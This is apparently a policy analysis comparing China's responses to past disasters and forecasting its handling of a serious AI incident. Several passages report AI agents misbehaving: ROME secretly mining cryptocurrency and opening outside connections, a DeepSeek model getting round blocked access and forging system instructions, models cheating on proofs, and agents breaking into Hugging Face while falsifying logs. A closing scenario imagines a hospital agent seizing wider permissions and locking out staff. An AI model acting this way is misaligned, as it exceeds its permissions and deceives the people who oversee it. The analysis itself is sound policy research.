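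Everyone else got advice in a notice from CNCERT. According to Digital Policy Alert's summary, the notice recommended running OpenClaw in isolation and installing security updates. It warned that the agent's weak default settings could let an attacker take full control of a computer, that the agent might delete important data after misreading a command, and that unverified plug-ins could steal passwords. Some companies were already cautious. The chairman of the carmaker Chery said he had asked his staff to wait until there was a training programme.

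This was a fast response, although Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China told Bloomberg that people were adopting such tools faster than regulators could react. The case was also easy because the complaints were public, so no hospital or county government had to report them to higher officials, and the software was foreign, so warning about it embarrassed nobody in the party. China had the same advantages when it reacted quickly to swine flu in 2009.

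Cities that subsidised OpenClaw start-ups were pursuing a central government goal. In August 2025, Beijing set a target for more than 70% of users or firms (accounts differ on which) to adopt AI agents and similar products by 2027. It restricted OpenClaw where the state's own data was at risk and left the rest of the market open. Wuhan's July draft, listed by the law firm Merits & Tree (2026), shows that the March warnings did not end local promotion.

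The subsidies could matter more in a worse incident, because a city that has paid for a start-up's agent has a reason to play down any harm the agent does. Local governments in Hunan similarly overlooked violations at fireworks factories. There is no evidence that any city has yet hidden an AI incident for this reason.

### The framework for agents

The 8 May document was China's first policy devoted to AI agents. The CAC issued it with the industry ministry and the National Development and Reform Commission, the state planning agency. It is a set of "implementation opinions", which ministries use to tell officials how to carry out a policy. Such opinions have less force than a law or regulation.

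China's policy framework for AI agents directs officials, and a company could hardly break it. Caixin's *China Issues Guidelines to Standardize AI Agent Development* (2026) accurately describes it as guidelines. The commentary in Geopolitechs' *China's first policy framework for AI agents* says that sensitive sectors "will face filing requirements, testing, product recalls" and official oversight, which could easily make the framework seem stricter than it is. The framework directs regulators to decide which uses to permit in those sectors and to apply such measures in accordance with existing laws and standards, so any power to order a recall would have to come from another rule. The full translation that follows the commentary contains no penalties and no date by which companies must comply.

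Half of its 38 points propose uses for agents, from dispatching electricity to preparing court documents. Ten deal with safety and regulation. The document says developers should distinguish between decisions only the user may make, those the agent may make with permission, and those it may make alone. It says regulators should improve early warning and develop ways to block an agent that misbehaves. It also encourages industry bodies to run voluntary credit ratings that would mark companies down for concealing defects. It doesn't specify whom a developer should tell when an agent gets out of control, or how soon, so the general rules on cybersecurity incidents apply.

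Regulators recognise the danger, at least officially. A CAC official told the press that the autonomy of agents had already created risks, including "loss of behavioral control". But Geopolitechs reports that many Chinese experts consider the more catastrophic scenarios overstated, because they think people can always limit an agent's computing power, money and permissions or switch it off.

### ROME

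ROME had already tested such limits in a small way. While its developers were training it to carry out programming and similar tasks, it began using some of their computing power to mine cryptocurrency and opened a connection to an outside computer, without being told to do either. The firewall of Alibaba's cloud service detected the activity first. The developers initially suspected an ordinary security problem and traced the activity to the agent only after comparing the firewall's alerts with its training records.

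They disclosed all this themselves in a technical report at the end of December 2025. Most news coverage came in March 2026, at the height of the OpenClaw craze. No Chinese authority is known to have reacted publicly.

The incident gives some support to experts who trust hard limits, since an ordinary firewall caught the agent. It also shows that a developer can have evidence of a dangerous event without recognising it. BGI Genomics was apparently in a similar position after it sequenced the new coronavirus in December 2019.

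ROME's developers deserve credit for their openness, though they risked little by it. The agent had caused no known harm outside the company, and the report was mainly about the agent's abilities and the tools used to train it. A team whose agent had shut down a hospital would risk losing its company, and perhaps being prosecuted, by publishing a similar account.

Other Chinese developers have reported minor misbehaviour. Alex Colville, an analyst at the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, reviewed their 2026 technical papers for *If Chinese AI Goes Rogue, Expect Opacity*. DeepSeek was the most forthcoming, reporting that its model found other routes to the code-sharing site GitHub after the developers had denied it access, tried to forge official system instructions and brought down internal systems. Moonshot admitted that its Kimi K3 model sometimes crashed the company's systems during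 training. MiniMax described how its models cheated on mathematical proofs but did not say whether they had tried to leave their test environment.

None of the papers Colville read describes an agent breaking out of a properly secured environment or damaging another organisation's systems, and no outside evaluator has found such a case. He doesn't treat this as proof that none occurred, because developers choose what to include in a technical paper and the authorities can influence that choice. Z.ai, for example, published a list of software weaknesses found by its GLM-5.3 model, all of which it said were already public. It later took the list down and said future findings would go through state databases.

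Colville compares this with an incident in July 2026, when agents built by OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, an American company that hosts AI models. The public heard about it first from Hugging Face, the victim, and later from OpenAI. Chinese rules require serious incidents to be reported to the authorities but do not require public disclosure, so he expects both the victim and the developer to be less reliable sources in China.

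On 30 September Zeng Yi, a scientist who directs an AI safety institute under Beijing's city government, told party officials in the Central Party School's newspaper that AI could cause a catastrophe comparable to Chernobyl. He argued that such a disaster was only a matter of time if the world kept putting competition first and covering up problems. The school evidently considers the subject acceptable for officials to discuss, at least in general terms.

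### The robotaxis that stopped in Wuhan

The clearest public failure of an automated system happened in Wuhan on the evening of 31 March 2026, when about 100 driverless taxis belonging to the internet company Baidu stalled in the middle of the road. Some were on main roads with passengers inside. One passenger said the car's emergency line kept disconnecting and that he rang customer service more than 20 times before anyone answered, according to the news site ifeng (2026). Nobody was hurt.

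The police confirmed the breakdown the next day and blamed a "system failure", Reuters (2026) reported, though 100 stationary cars would have been hard to hide. Baidu suspended its service across the city. On 2 April an official at Wuhan's transport bureau promised that the authorities would publish their investigation's findings.

The central government soon stepped in. According to The Star's *China suspends autonomous driving permits after Baidu outage* (2026), three agencies, including the industry ministry, called in officials from every city with driverless taxis or trials and told them to carry out their own safety reviews. The agencies also stopped issuing new permits, which affected Baidu's competitors too. This account comes from unnamed sources, and the agencies did not answer questions. Regulators had also frozen permits in late 2024, after protests by Wuhan residents who feared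 that taxi drivers would lose their jobs to the cars.

The freeze resembles the nationwide inspections that followed Tianjin and the Liushenyu mine explosion, because one company's failure led to restrictions on a whole industry. It may have been less complete than it sounded. Pony.ai, a competitor, expanded its fleet from 1,446 cars at the end of March to 1,975 at the end of June, according to the Vietnamese article *Các hãng taxi tự lái Trung Quốc tăng số lượng phương tiện* in Báo Mới. Some of the added cars may already have had permits.

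It was also short. San Vicente (2026) reported in *La Chine autorise de nouveau la circulation des robotaxis* that China was authorising robotaxis again by 23 July. Baidu's cars returned to parts of Wuhan in early August without an announcement, mostly in the suburbs, where traffic is lighter. On 5 September the Chinese site FintecDaily (2026) noted that Baidu had still not disclosed what caused the breakdown or what it had changed. The official findings promised in April do not seem to have appeared either, and no manager or official is known to have been punished.

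This may not strictly have been an AI failure. An industry insider quoted by FintecDaily thought the cars had probably detected a fault and stopped as a precaution, as Waymo's cars did in San Francisco during a power cut in December 2025. But the authorities had to respond before they knew the cause, as they would in a serious AI incident. They promptly acknowledged the event and stopped the service, but they have been much less open about what went wrong. Because nobody died, they were under little pressure to publish anything.

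### Routine punishment

The CAC punishes AI products in large numbers, though mostly for the content they produce. On 30 April 2026 it announced a campaign against abuses of AI, covering developers, apps and agents. In early July the CAC reported that the campaign had removed more than 14,000 illegal products, deleted over 6 million posts and closed more than 26,000 accounts, according to MLex's *China removes 14,000 illegal AI products in nationwide cleanup* (2026). Merits & Tree's digest says the authorities had "dealt with" (处置) the 14,000 products, a term that could include milder measures than removal.

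On 2 September, Xinhua's *China cracks down on AI misuse* (2026) gave a second set of figures: 5.61 million posts, 49,000 accounts and 2,400 websites and apps. The number of posts is lower than in July, so these can't be running totals for the whole campaign, and adding the two sets together would be risky.

The examples the CAC chose to publish include social media accounts that used cloned faces and voices to impersonate public figures, and sites hosting sexually explicit agents. Xinhua presents the large companies more favorably, listing ByteDance, Tencent, Alibaba and Baidu among those that tightened their checks. Digital Policy Alert describes the July results as an investigation "involving" Huawei, Alibaba, DeepSeek and two other developers, but records no penalty against them.

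Regulators do sometimes punish larger platforms, as they did in April when three failed to label AI-generated content. The measures ranged from official inquiries to warnings, and the individuals responsible were also penalised, according to Xinhua's *Chinese internet platforms punished for AI-generated content labeling violations* (2026). None of this shows how the CAC would treat an important developer whose model had hurt people. Deleting posts is routine for the agency and puts no major company at risk.

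The police deal with individual users. Global Times' *China's MPS details 10 cases of AI-generated online rumors* describes cases that the Ministry of Public Security publicised on 24 November. The police took criminal measures against a man surnamed Ma for a fake video of a famous glass-bottomed bridge in Hunan collapsing. Another user received a lighter, administrative penalty for a fake video of a factory making toxic rice. These videos were false and alarming, so punishing their makers is easy to defend. But the police would have the same powers in a real disaster, and a genuine video of an AI system's failure might at first look much like a fake one.

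### Data that may have reached an American company

The most sensitive case of the year began on 10 September, when the American developer Anthropic alleged that seven Chinese companies had secretly passed their customers' requests to its Claude models and collected the answers, in some cases to train their own models. Anthropic counted roughly 190 million exchanges. Some of the conversations it said came through Moonshot and DeepSeek contained sensitive information.

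Twelve days later, The Information's *China Probes DeepSeek, Moonshot Over Potential Data Leaks to Anthropic* reported that the CAC was investigating DeepSeek and Moonshot. The agency had sent officials to their offices to question senior executives and staff. The Standard's *DeepSeek and Moonshot AI face Beijing's probe over potential data leaks* said the government feared that military, police and corporate information had reached the United States. The CAC had summoned all seven companies but was not focusing on Alibaba, although Anthropic attributed more than 151 million of the exchanges to Alibaba. One of the reporters said the examples in Anthropic's report had drawn attention to DeepSeek and Moonshot.

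The evidence for the investigation is thin, because it comes from unnamed people and *China is investigating the AI labs Anthropic named* (Stan, 2026) could not confirm it independently. If both the report and Anthropic's allegations are true, the companies had been sending customers' data abroad since at least the summer, and the government became alarmed only when a foreign competitor published the details. Beijing also learned about the tainted milk of 2008 from foreigners.

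This case comes closer to political embarrassment than the others because the data may have included state secrets, but any blame would fall on two private companies rather than on officials. The CAC had announced no penalty by 22 September, and no outcome appears to have become public since.

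## What the disasters have in common and how strong the pattern is

Seven of the disasters left enough evidence to compare them on all four questions. The delays in the table run from the first known case of each epidemic, the first complaints about the milk, and each accident itself.

| Disaster | Top leaders knew or acted | Public knew | Who took command | Who was punished at the top | What lasted |
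|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SARS, 2003 | 137 days (first directive) | 87 days (first figures), 155 days (Beijing's corrected count) | Vice-premier | Health minister, mayor of Beijing | Direct reporting system, emergency law |
| Tainted milk, 2008 | About 9 months | About 9 months | Leading group under the health ministry | Head of the national quality agency, two city leaders | Food-safety law |
| Wenzhou train crash, 2011 | Within a day | Minutes | Vice-premier | No serving minister; three regional railway managers | Separate safety regulator |
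| Tianjin explosion, 2015 | Hours | Minutes | The city, with a state councillor on site | No minister; 49 people convicted, including the city's transport chief | Merger of safety agencies in 2018 |
| Xiangshui explosion, 2019 | About a day | At once | State councillor | No minister; 61 officials disciplined | Closure of chemical parks |
| COVID-19, 2020 | 30 days, by Xi's own account | 23 days (first notice), 43 days (spread between people) | Premier | No minister; party secretaries of Hubei and Wuhan | Disease-control administration, revised law |
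| Liushenyu mine explosion, 2026 | Within a day | By the next morning, with wrong figures | Vice-premier | No minister so far; local and provincial officials under investigation | Too early to tell |

### What recurs

The length of the delay depended on how quickly the harm became visible. SARS, the tainted milk and COVID-19 made people ill gradually, and each illness could be mistaken for an ordinary one. The public took weeks or months to learn of them, but knew about the crash and the explosions by the next morning at the latest.

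Most of the accidents also had a slow phase. Ruihai's depot, the waste at Xiangshui and the hidden tunnels at Liushenyu were all dangerous well before the explosions, and in each case regulators had seen part of the problem. News of the danger stalled, much as news of the epidemics did.

All three slow disasters also coincided with an event that officials did not want to spoil. Beijing's first SARS patients arrived during the National People's Congress, and Sanlu's test results came a week before the Olympics. *Navigating the dual dilemma between lives, rights and livelihoods*, which compares COVID-19 policies in three Asian countries, says that the authorities in Wuhan and Hubei prioritized public order during their political meetings in January 2020. This is suggestive, but China has so many congresses, anniversaries and holidays that a disaster lasting several weeks will nearly always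 overlap with one.

The central government took command in every case but Tianjin. But the rank of the official it sent didn't correspond to the number of deaths. A state councillor went to Tianjin, where 165 people died, while a vice-premier, who ranks higher, took charge after the Liuyang fireworks explosion, which killed 37. Rank may depend as much on who is responsible for work safety at the time as on how alarmed the leaders are.

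China mobilised quickly every time, but the controls lasted for very different periods. The national SARS campaign ended within months, while zero-COVID lasted almost three years. Shanxi's governor was calling for full coal output four months after the Liushenyu explosion. Coal shortages raised prices quickly, and no national leader had tied his reputation to keeping mines closed.

*Legitimizing Postcrisis Policy Change* (2022) examines why some crises lead to bigger reforms than others by analysing what national leaders said about SARS, the 2008 Sichuan earthquake and the 2009 swine flu. Major changes followed when leaders acknowledged the crisis, admitted that the existing system had failed and made specific proposals. Changes were minor when leaders played the crisis down, blamed outside forces or kept their proposals vague. The study argues that leaders choose their words to justify changes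 they already want, so a frank speech is better read as a sign that they plan reform than as a cause of it. COVID-19 fits this pattern only loosely, because leaders called their record a miracle but still reorganised disease control.

### Who loses a post

The authorities punished officials below the top leadership in every case, including African swine fever, a pig disease that reached China in August 2018 and has been studied much less. By the end of that year they had punished 223 people in three provinces, according to Caixin Global's *More Than 200 Punished for Dereliction of Duty in Swine Fever Outbreak* (2019). In Wuhan, 620 officials had been penalized by 21 February 2020, according to *The Lessons and Experiences That Can Be Learned From China*.

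The punishments continued throughout zero-COVID. China Daily (2021) reported nearly 100 such cases in one month of that summer's Delta outbreak. Five vice-mayors received penalties, and three district party secretaries and three city health directors lost their posts. During the Omicron wave, the South China Morning Post counted at least 74 officials sacked or reprimanded.

Ministers lose their posts much less regularly. Swaine writes that the central authorities punished only local officials over SARS, as they did over COVID-19, but the health minister was also dismissed over SARS. De Sapio notes that the forestry minister and the head of civil aviation lost their posts after accidents and scandals in 1987 and 1988. He thinks personal networks and factional politics largely decided such cases in the 1980s. The 2003 dismissals, one from each political camp, suggest that these factors still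 played a part.

De Sapio has also done the largest study of who gets punished. He collected 104 official reports on accidents that killed at least 30 people, covering about 78% of all such accidents between 2000 and 2015. The reports listed 2,508 people in the party, government and state companies who were penalized, 938 of whom faced criminal prosecution. He graded each penalty from 0 (a talking-to) to 6 (expulsion from the party or civil service) and used an ordered logistic regression, which estimates how each factor changes the odds of a harsher penalty while holding the others constant. A coefficient of *b* multiplies those odds by e^*b*.

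| Factor | Coefficient | Odds multiplied by |
|---|---|---|
| A known cover-up | 0.507 | 1.66 |
| Working for a state company | 0.462 | 1.59 |
| A mining accident | 0.318 | 1.37 |
| One full step up in rank | −0.759 | 0.47 |
| Being a party secretary | −0.779 | 0.46 |
| A post in one of the ten most influential bureaus | −0.794 | 0.45 |

Cover-ups seem to bring harsher penalties, as they should under the rules. Higher death tolls don't seem to, although De Sapio expected them to. He attributes the milder treatment of senior and well-placed officials to their influence over investigations, which police and party organs help to run. He may well be right, but a county mine inspector is also usually closer to the negligence than a provincial leader and might deserve the heavier penalty.

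The data include only people whom investigators had decided to punish. Officials powerful enough to stay out of the reports don't appear, so the real advantage of rank could be larger.

### Why warnings stall

Researchers have offered several explanations for the delays, and the cases don't all support the same one.

Fear of punishment is the most common reason officials hide problems. Wang, Xiao and colleagues (2020), in *New development*, describe an "accountability paradox", in which penalties meant to make officials more responsible lead them to avoid responsibility. Suppose an official expects a penalty R for reporting a problem and a penalty C for hiding it and being found out, and the chance of discovery is q. A purely selfish official hides the problem if q × C is less than R. If C is twice R, such an official hides the problem whenever the chance of discovery is below one half.

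This explains why officials hid illnesses in babies and single deaths in mines but did not try to hide a huge, visible explosion in Tianjin. It also shows why harsher penalties can backfire. Raising the penalty for accidents gives officials more reason to hide them, and China has tended to do this while also raising the penalty for cover-ups, which has the opposite effect.

Large cover-ups are risky partly because they need so many helpers. De Sapio read more than 30 reports on failed cover-ups. In nearly all of them, police had issued false death certificates and civil affairs offices had supplied fake cremation orders. Transport officials moved bodies to other cities, and finance bureaus altered wage records. Local governments typically reported a death toll low enough to lower the accident's severity rating by two grades. Even a small accident could attract national attention if they were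 caught. In 2010 the State Council investigated a Guizhou mine accident that killed only 12 people, because local officials had tried to hide all the deaths.

The evidence that fear delayed the warning from Wuhan is weaker. Wang and colleagues cite threats against staff at Wuhan Central Hospital, which help explain why doctors kept quiet but don't show what the city's leaders feared. They also mention Qianjiang, a smaller city in Hubei that closed almost a week before Wuhan and had far fewer infections per person. Its leaders worked under the same accountability rules and provincial government as Wuhan's, so fear of punishment didn't make delay inevitable.

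Under zero-COVID, the same incentives produced overreaction. *Crisis Control in Top-down Bureaucracy* (Gong, Yan and Zhao, 2023) compared the daily COVID-19 risk levels of Chinese prefectures with the careers of their leaders. Leaders with better promotion prospects reacted more strongly to new cases. Wang and colleagues propose forgiving officials for false alarms and punishing them heavily for under-reporting and delay. In 2016 the central government had called for tolerating some honest mistakes, but it remained unclear which ones.

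To explain the delays, Shangguan and colleagues emphasise the many levels of approval a case must pass before the public hears of it. This fits Guangdong in January 2003, when a secret report went unopened for three days until someone senior enough could open it. However, the approvals don't take long when officials follow the rules, which allow seven hours for news of a major workplace accident to reach the ministry. A delay of several weeks requires someone to hold the report back, and in Wuhan officials added new approval stages after news of the outbreak had leaked.

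Division between agencies best explains Tianjin, where each regulator saw only part of what Ruihai was doing, and it contributed to the uncounted military patients in Beijing. *Appraisal of China's Response to the Outbreak of COVID-19* describes a similar gap in Wuhan between disease-control staff, who could not treat patients, and hospital doctors, who had little experience of investigating or reporting outbreaks. The surveillance system for the new disease was not connected to the national reporting network until 14 January 2020.

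Some of the evidence suggests that the central leadership would rather not know about problems. State-secrets rules kept Guangdong's outbreak quiet in 2003, and in January 2020 the National Health Commission banned laboratories from publishing. *Conditional transparency*, a study of early COVID-19 news coverage, argues more generally that controlling information can help rulers stay in power but leaves them unaware of problems until people protest.

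Central leaders seem to want bad news for themselves but don't want the public to have it. The government spent US$100 million on a disease-reporting network, which it would hardly have done if it wanted to stay ignorant. But it is hard to keep bad news from the public without also keeping some of it from leaders, because a doctor who is forbidden to warn other doctors is less likely to learn that his strange case is one of many.

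### What reporters may expose

Journalists can tell central leaders what local officials leave out. *China's Strategic Censorship* (Lorentzen, 2014) uses a formal model to show why an authoritarian government might let them. A government that bans all critical reporting loses a check on bad officials, but if it allows everything, citizens may discover that discontent is widespread and rise up together. Under some conditions, its best choice is to permit some investigative reporting on lower-level officials and adjust how much it allows as social tension changes.

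Tianjin fits this model well because reporters were able to expose a private company and its local protectors for several days. Wenzhou fits less well because the target was a central ministry, though its former minister was already in custody.

The milk case shows how the strategy can fail. The central government kept *Southern Weekly* from reporting on the sick babies before the Olympics, and so missed a warning it could have had six weeks earlier. The model also treats the government as a single decision-maker, whereas China has censors at every level. The provincial propaganda bureau that stopped SARS coverage in February 2003 was protecting Guangdong's officials from embarrassment in front of Beijing as well as the local public.

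Shao (2018) argues in *Dilemma of Criticism* that earlier theories don't distinguish enough between kinds of criticism, which can threaten a government's legitimacy in different ways and so worry censors for different reasons. This may explain why, after Tianjin, censors left up several articles about Ruihai's owners, which blamed a corrupt company, but removed one about the unprepared firefighters, which raised doubts about the state's own rescue.

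The criticism that officials tolerate often concerns small matters. Made in China Journal's *Legitimacy on Air* describes local television programmes that investigate slow services and poor infrastructure, and argues that this "controlled criticism" makes the state look responsive. These programmes are unlikely to uncover an epidemic, though they may get local problems fixed, such as a road in need of repair.

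In an extension of the model, the internet could make the traditional press less free, because it increases the amount of information that the government can't control. Censorship did become stricter between the Sichuan earthquake of 2008 and the Guangdong expressway collapse of 2024. But Xi's general tightening of political control would have had the same effect, so the trend doesn't test the theory.

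### How much seven cases can prove

The link between slow harm and late warning is the strongest part of the pattern. If three late warnings were distributed at random among the seven disasters, the chance that they would match exactly the three slow ones would be 1 in 35. That figure makes the evidence look stronger than it is, because nobody chose these cases at random. The link is also partly true by definition, because officials cannot hide an explosion in a city of 11 million.

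The evidence on ministers is far weaker. Two heads of central ministries or agencies lost their posts, in 2003 and 2008, both under Hu Jintao, who led the party during three of the seven disasters. The probability that both losses would occur under Hu by chance is 1 in 7. Both also followed slow disasters, and because there were three of those too, the probability is the same. So Xi may protect ministers more than Hu did, or ministers may lose their posts only when officials have concealed something slow and frightening. The two cases that separate these explanations support different ones. COVID-19 was slow and partly concealed, yet no minister lost his post over it, which favours the first. The Wenzhou crash favours the second, because no serving minister lost his post even though Hu was in charge.

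A list of famous disasters will also contain too many cover-ups, because a cover-up can help make a disaster famous. People remember SARS partly because officials hid it. Officials concealed the event itself in three of the seven disasters, whereas only about a fifth of the people in De Sapio's data had been involved in an accident with a known cover-up.

Successful cover-ups bias the record in the opposite direction. Suppose officials try to conceal 50 out of 100 disasters and half of those attempts succeed. Outsiders then know of 75 disasters, 25 of them with a failed cover-up, and conclude that officials try to conceal a third of disasters rather than half. Nobody knows how many attempts succeed in China, so we can't say which bias is larger. But reported deaths bunch just below official ceilings, which suggests that some attempts succeed every year.

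Conditions also changed between cases. Wuhan had a direct reporting system that Guangdong lacked in 2003, but its journalists worked under tighter control than those who exposed Sanlu. Yuan (2023), in *Government Legitimacy and International Image*, compares four Chinese epidemics and finds that the government learned from each and handled the next one better, until COVID-19. Anyone who had studied the cases up to 2013 would probably have predicted a quick warning from Wuhan.

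Companies and officials from democracies have shown some of the same pattern. Fonterra, a New Zealand company, learned about the melamine on the same day as the Shijiazhuang government, yet the news took more than five weeks to reach Beijing. In Flint, Michigan, officials dismissed complaints about the drinking water for more than a year after the city changed its supply in April 2014, although the water was exposing children to lead. When a local paediatrician published blood tests in 2015, state officials first disputed her figures. But she could hold a press conference without police intervention, and the state conceded within weeks that she was right.

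Democracies don't necessarily do better once a response begins. Schwartz (2012), in *Compensating for the ‘Authoritarian Advantage’ in Crisis Response*, judges China's handling of SARS relatively effective and Taiwan's relatively ineffective. He credits China's centralised decision-making, public support and the government's relations with the media. This fairly describes the campaign after 20 April 2003, but the government's control of the media had helped officials hide Beijing's patients in the weeks before.

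## What the pattern predicts for a serious AI incident

### Published forecasts

In the best-known forecast, *China Is Flirting With AI Catastrophe* (*Foreign Affairs*, 2023), Drexel and Kelley argued that the danger of AI accidents is greatest in China and that Beijing's response to one would be "calamitous". Both then worked at the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. They think Chinese companies and officials accept risks that would worry Americans, partly because a country that is behind in AI has more reason to gamble than the leader. They expect officials to hide early signs of trouble, as happened with SARS and COVID-19. They also describe "disaster amnesia", in which censors keep accidents out of the public's memory and nobody presses for better safety.

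The earlier disasters are far better evidence that officials hide warnings than that China forgets their lessons. Drexel and Kelley write that China has little accountability for mistakes and that the tainted milk and the Wenzhou crash did little for public safety. But courts convicted 49 people over Tianjin, the milk scandal led to a new food-safety law, and the crash helped end the railway ministry's supervision of itself. Many officials hide accidents because they expect punishment. "Calamitous" also describes the weeks before 20 January 2020 much better than the three months after. Swaine found that China's crisis procedures generally worked very well once they had started, with early reporting the main exception.

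Whether accidents are more likely in China is a separate question, and we can't answer it from past disasters. The best-known runaway agents so far were American. Nearly 700 agents built with OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, according to a Reuters report that VOA cites. This doesn't refute Drexel and Kelley, because American incidents are also easier to find out about.

The main reply to them is that Beijing has started to prepare before a disaster. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* makes this case. A post on the same research, *Emergency response measures for catastrophic AI risk*, makes it most directly, noting that Xi wants officials to identify AI risks in advance and that "emergency response" in official Chinese usage includes prevention and early detection. In September 2024, leading Chinese scientists Andrew Yao, Zhang Hongjiang and Xue Lan also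 joined foreign experts in calling for institutions to prepare for AI emergencies.

Still, Zhang and colleagues consider China's preparations underdeveloped, and preparing for a disaster doesn't guarantee that anyone will report it. *Will China Respond to the Next Novel Infectious Disease Better* (Yang, 2026) notes that China had spent the years since SARS trying to strengthen its disease surveillance when COVID-19 appeared.

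Some newer forecasts concern a different kind of crisis. Singer argues in *How China's AI diffusion plan could backfire* that embedding AI throughout society could produce huge growth but also speed up social unrest. Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy, asked roughly a dozen influential people in the field to rank seven risks. Job losses ranked sixth in early 2024 but second in early 2026, just behind misinformation and far ahead of everything else, including catastrophes. In *China is getting worried about AI & jobs*, he calls these surveys very unscientific. But if the ranking is roughly right, an official who hears of an AI emergency may worry first about what people are saying online.

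Alex Colville expects secrecy if a Chinese developer's system gets out of control. None of these forecasts describes how a crisis would unfold day by day.

### How an AI incident differs from a virus or a warehouse

In the earlier disasters, warnings came early when the harm was sudden and late when it was slow. An AI incident could be sudden and still leave the public uninformed, because people may see the damage but not its cause. When Baidu's taxis stopped in Wuhan, everyone on the road knew within minutes. Several other vehicles rear-ended them, and one passenger was stuck on an elevated road for nearly two hours. The police blamed only a "system failure". ifeng later reported that the cars had lost contact with Baidu's cloud platform and stopped where they were, as programmed.

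After the Tianjin explosion, investigators could test the water and compare customs records with the company's paperwork. The main evidence about an AI agent would be computer logs that the developer holds. Even the developer may be unable to trust those logs, because an agent, unlike a virus or a warehouse full of chemicals, could tamper with them. The agents that broke into Hugging Face tried to hide their activity by falsifying logs, according to the same Reuters report.

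Software can also spread much faster than a disease. In May 2017 the WannaCry ransomware, a program that encrypts files and demands payment, infected more than 200,000 computers in 100 countries within a day, according to the British foreign-policy institute Chatham House. Suppose it had started on one machine and grown at a steady exponential rate. The number of infected machines after *t* hours would then be

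N(t) = 200,000^(t/24)

At a steady growth rate, the number would multiply by about 7.6 (200,000^(1/6)) every four hours, while a week's delay multiplied China's COVID-19 cases by only 2.5 to 3. The attack probably didn't grow that steadily, but the comparison shows why even China's four-hour reporting deadline could be too slow.

Few people outside the company would understand what had happened. In 2003 the government had its own virologists, although the most senior one got the cause of SARS wrong. With a new AI model, the government would depend heavily on the developer's engineers. China has a growing number of organisations that test AI for safety, but Carnegie Endowment (2025) describes the science of measuring AI safety as still immature, in China and elsewhere.

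Private expertise could also speed up the response. Private companies led the first efforts against WannaCry, and an independent researcher stopped it from spreading by buying a domain name, which he could do without government approval. But a company may prefer to repair the fault quietly, as Sanlu did when it withdrew some of its milk powder and kept selling the rest.

Beijing would find it harder to blame a province for a serious AI incident, because AI is a national priority. aisafetychina finds that the current five-year plan gives AI a higher status than the last one did, both in the economy and in safety policy. Jamestown Foundation (2025) argues that Beijing wants to control the most advanced systems itself and to spread AI through the economy, and that it sees each goal as helping the other. In 2020 the leadership could accuse Hubei's officials of failing to carry out its policy,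 but a party secretary who had put AI agents in hospitals would have been following national policy.

The Wenzhou crash is the closest parallel because high-speed rail, like AI, was a national project. No serving minister lost his post over the crash. After an AI disaster, the leadership would likewise have good reason to blame a company's managers and the officials who supervised them, and to leave its AI policy unchanged.

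National borders would also do less to slow an AI incident. COVID-19 took weeks to reach Thailand, but an AI agent could reach a foreign network in the same minute as a Chinese one. Foreign victims might then alert Beijing, as Fonterra's directors eventually did through New Zealand's government. They might also suspect an attack, and the planned channel with Washington might help clear up the confusion.

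### One month in a hospital crisis

Suppose a company in Shenzhen sells an AI agent that manages patient records, drug orders and operating schedules for 60 hospitals in Hunan province. At 08:00 on a Tuesday the agent starts a routine update, gives itself wider permissions and locks the staff out. Hospitals cancel operations and turn ambulances away. By evening, five patients who would probably have lived with normal treatment have died. Only the company's engineers can see that the agent exceeded its instructions.

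The predictions below follow the earlier cases as closely as possible. The confidence levels are judgments, because seven disasters and a few small AI alarms can't support percentages.

| When | Prediction | Closest case | Confidence | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First hour | Patients and staff post about the failure before officials confirm it | Tianjin, 2015 | Very confident | Officials announce it first |
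| First hour | The first public explanation is a "system failure" that leaves out the agent | Wuhan robotaxis, 2026 | Fairly confident | The company says at once that its agent exceeded its instructions |
| First day | A central official takes charge | Liushenyu, 2026 | Confident | Hunan is still running the response alone on Friday |
| First day | Propaganda officials restrict independent reporting | Tianjin, 2015 | Very confident | Reporters freely publish the company's logs |
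| First week | Regulators restrict similar agents from other companies | Wuhan robotaxis, 2026 | Confident | Only the Shenzhen company faces restrictions |
| First week | Police detain company managers, while every minister keeps his post | Tianjin, 2015 | Fairly confident | A minister is dismissed, or nobody is detained |
| First month | The official death toll leaves out patients who died because treatment came late | COVID-19, December 2022 | Fairly confident | Officials count those deaths |
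| First month | The government publishes no full technical account | Wuhan robotaxis, 2026 | Unsure | Investigators explain publicly how the agent got its permissions |

In the first hour, the company's manager would have to decide how much to tell the authorities, making the same calculation as an official with an accident to hide. Suppose again that the penalty for a failed cover-up is twice the penalty for reporting the truth. Everyone can see that the hospitals have stopped working, so trying to hide the failure would almost certainly bring the doubled penalty. But only the engineers have seen what the agent did. If the manager puts the chance of discovery at 30%, the expected penalty for hiding the agent's role is only 0.6 times the penalty for admitting it.

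A purely selfish manager would therefore report the failure immediately but keep quiet about the agent. This may not work for long, because once investigators from Beijing copied the company's records, discovery would become much more likely and the manager would have a reason to talk. An honest manager might also get the cause wrong at first, as ROME's developers did when they mistook their agent's behaviour for an ordinary security problem.

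Hospitals that had never used the agent could also stop working. During WannaCry, some British hospital trusts switched off their own systems as a precaution because they had not received central advice early enough. The attack disrupted services widely and cost Britain's National Health Service £92 million. Prompt advice from Beijing could prevent much of this further disruption, but only if the company had admitted which software was responsible.

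By the end of the first day, Beijing would have a practical reason to take over as well as a political one, because the hospitals are in Hunan, the company is in Guangdong, and neither province can give the other orders. Five deaths would put the incident in only the second-lowest grade of workplace accident, which a city normally investigates. So the prediction that a central official would take charge depends on alarm about AI and about other hospitals, not on the death count.

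The official's rank is much harder to predict. A vice-premier seems likely if the failure stayed in Hunan, and the premier if it spread to other provinces. China's leaders took five or six days to set up the SARS and COVID-19 commands after they accepted the danger. They could probably move faster here, since it would be obvious that the hospitals had stopped working.

Officials might also suggest early on that a foreign power was responsible. No earlier disaster supports this prediction, so it is little more than a guess. But the minister of state security has already written about hostile forces using AI, and an attack from abroad would embarrass Beijing less than a failure of its own AI policy.

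The robotaxi case is a useful guide to the restrictions regulators would impose in the first week. The Straits Times' *China suspends new autonomous driving permits after Baidu outage* reports that companies could not add cars, start new trials or enter new cities. Baidu's rivals kept their existing services running. Regulators would probably treat hospital agents similarly, stopping new installations but leaving most existing ones in place with more human supervision. A complete ban would interrupt treatment at hospitals that depend on the software. The precedent is somewhat uncertain, since The Standard's *China suspends new autonomous vehicle permits after Baidu outage, Bloomberg News reports* notes that the account came from unnamed sources and that Reuters could not immediately verify it.

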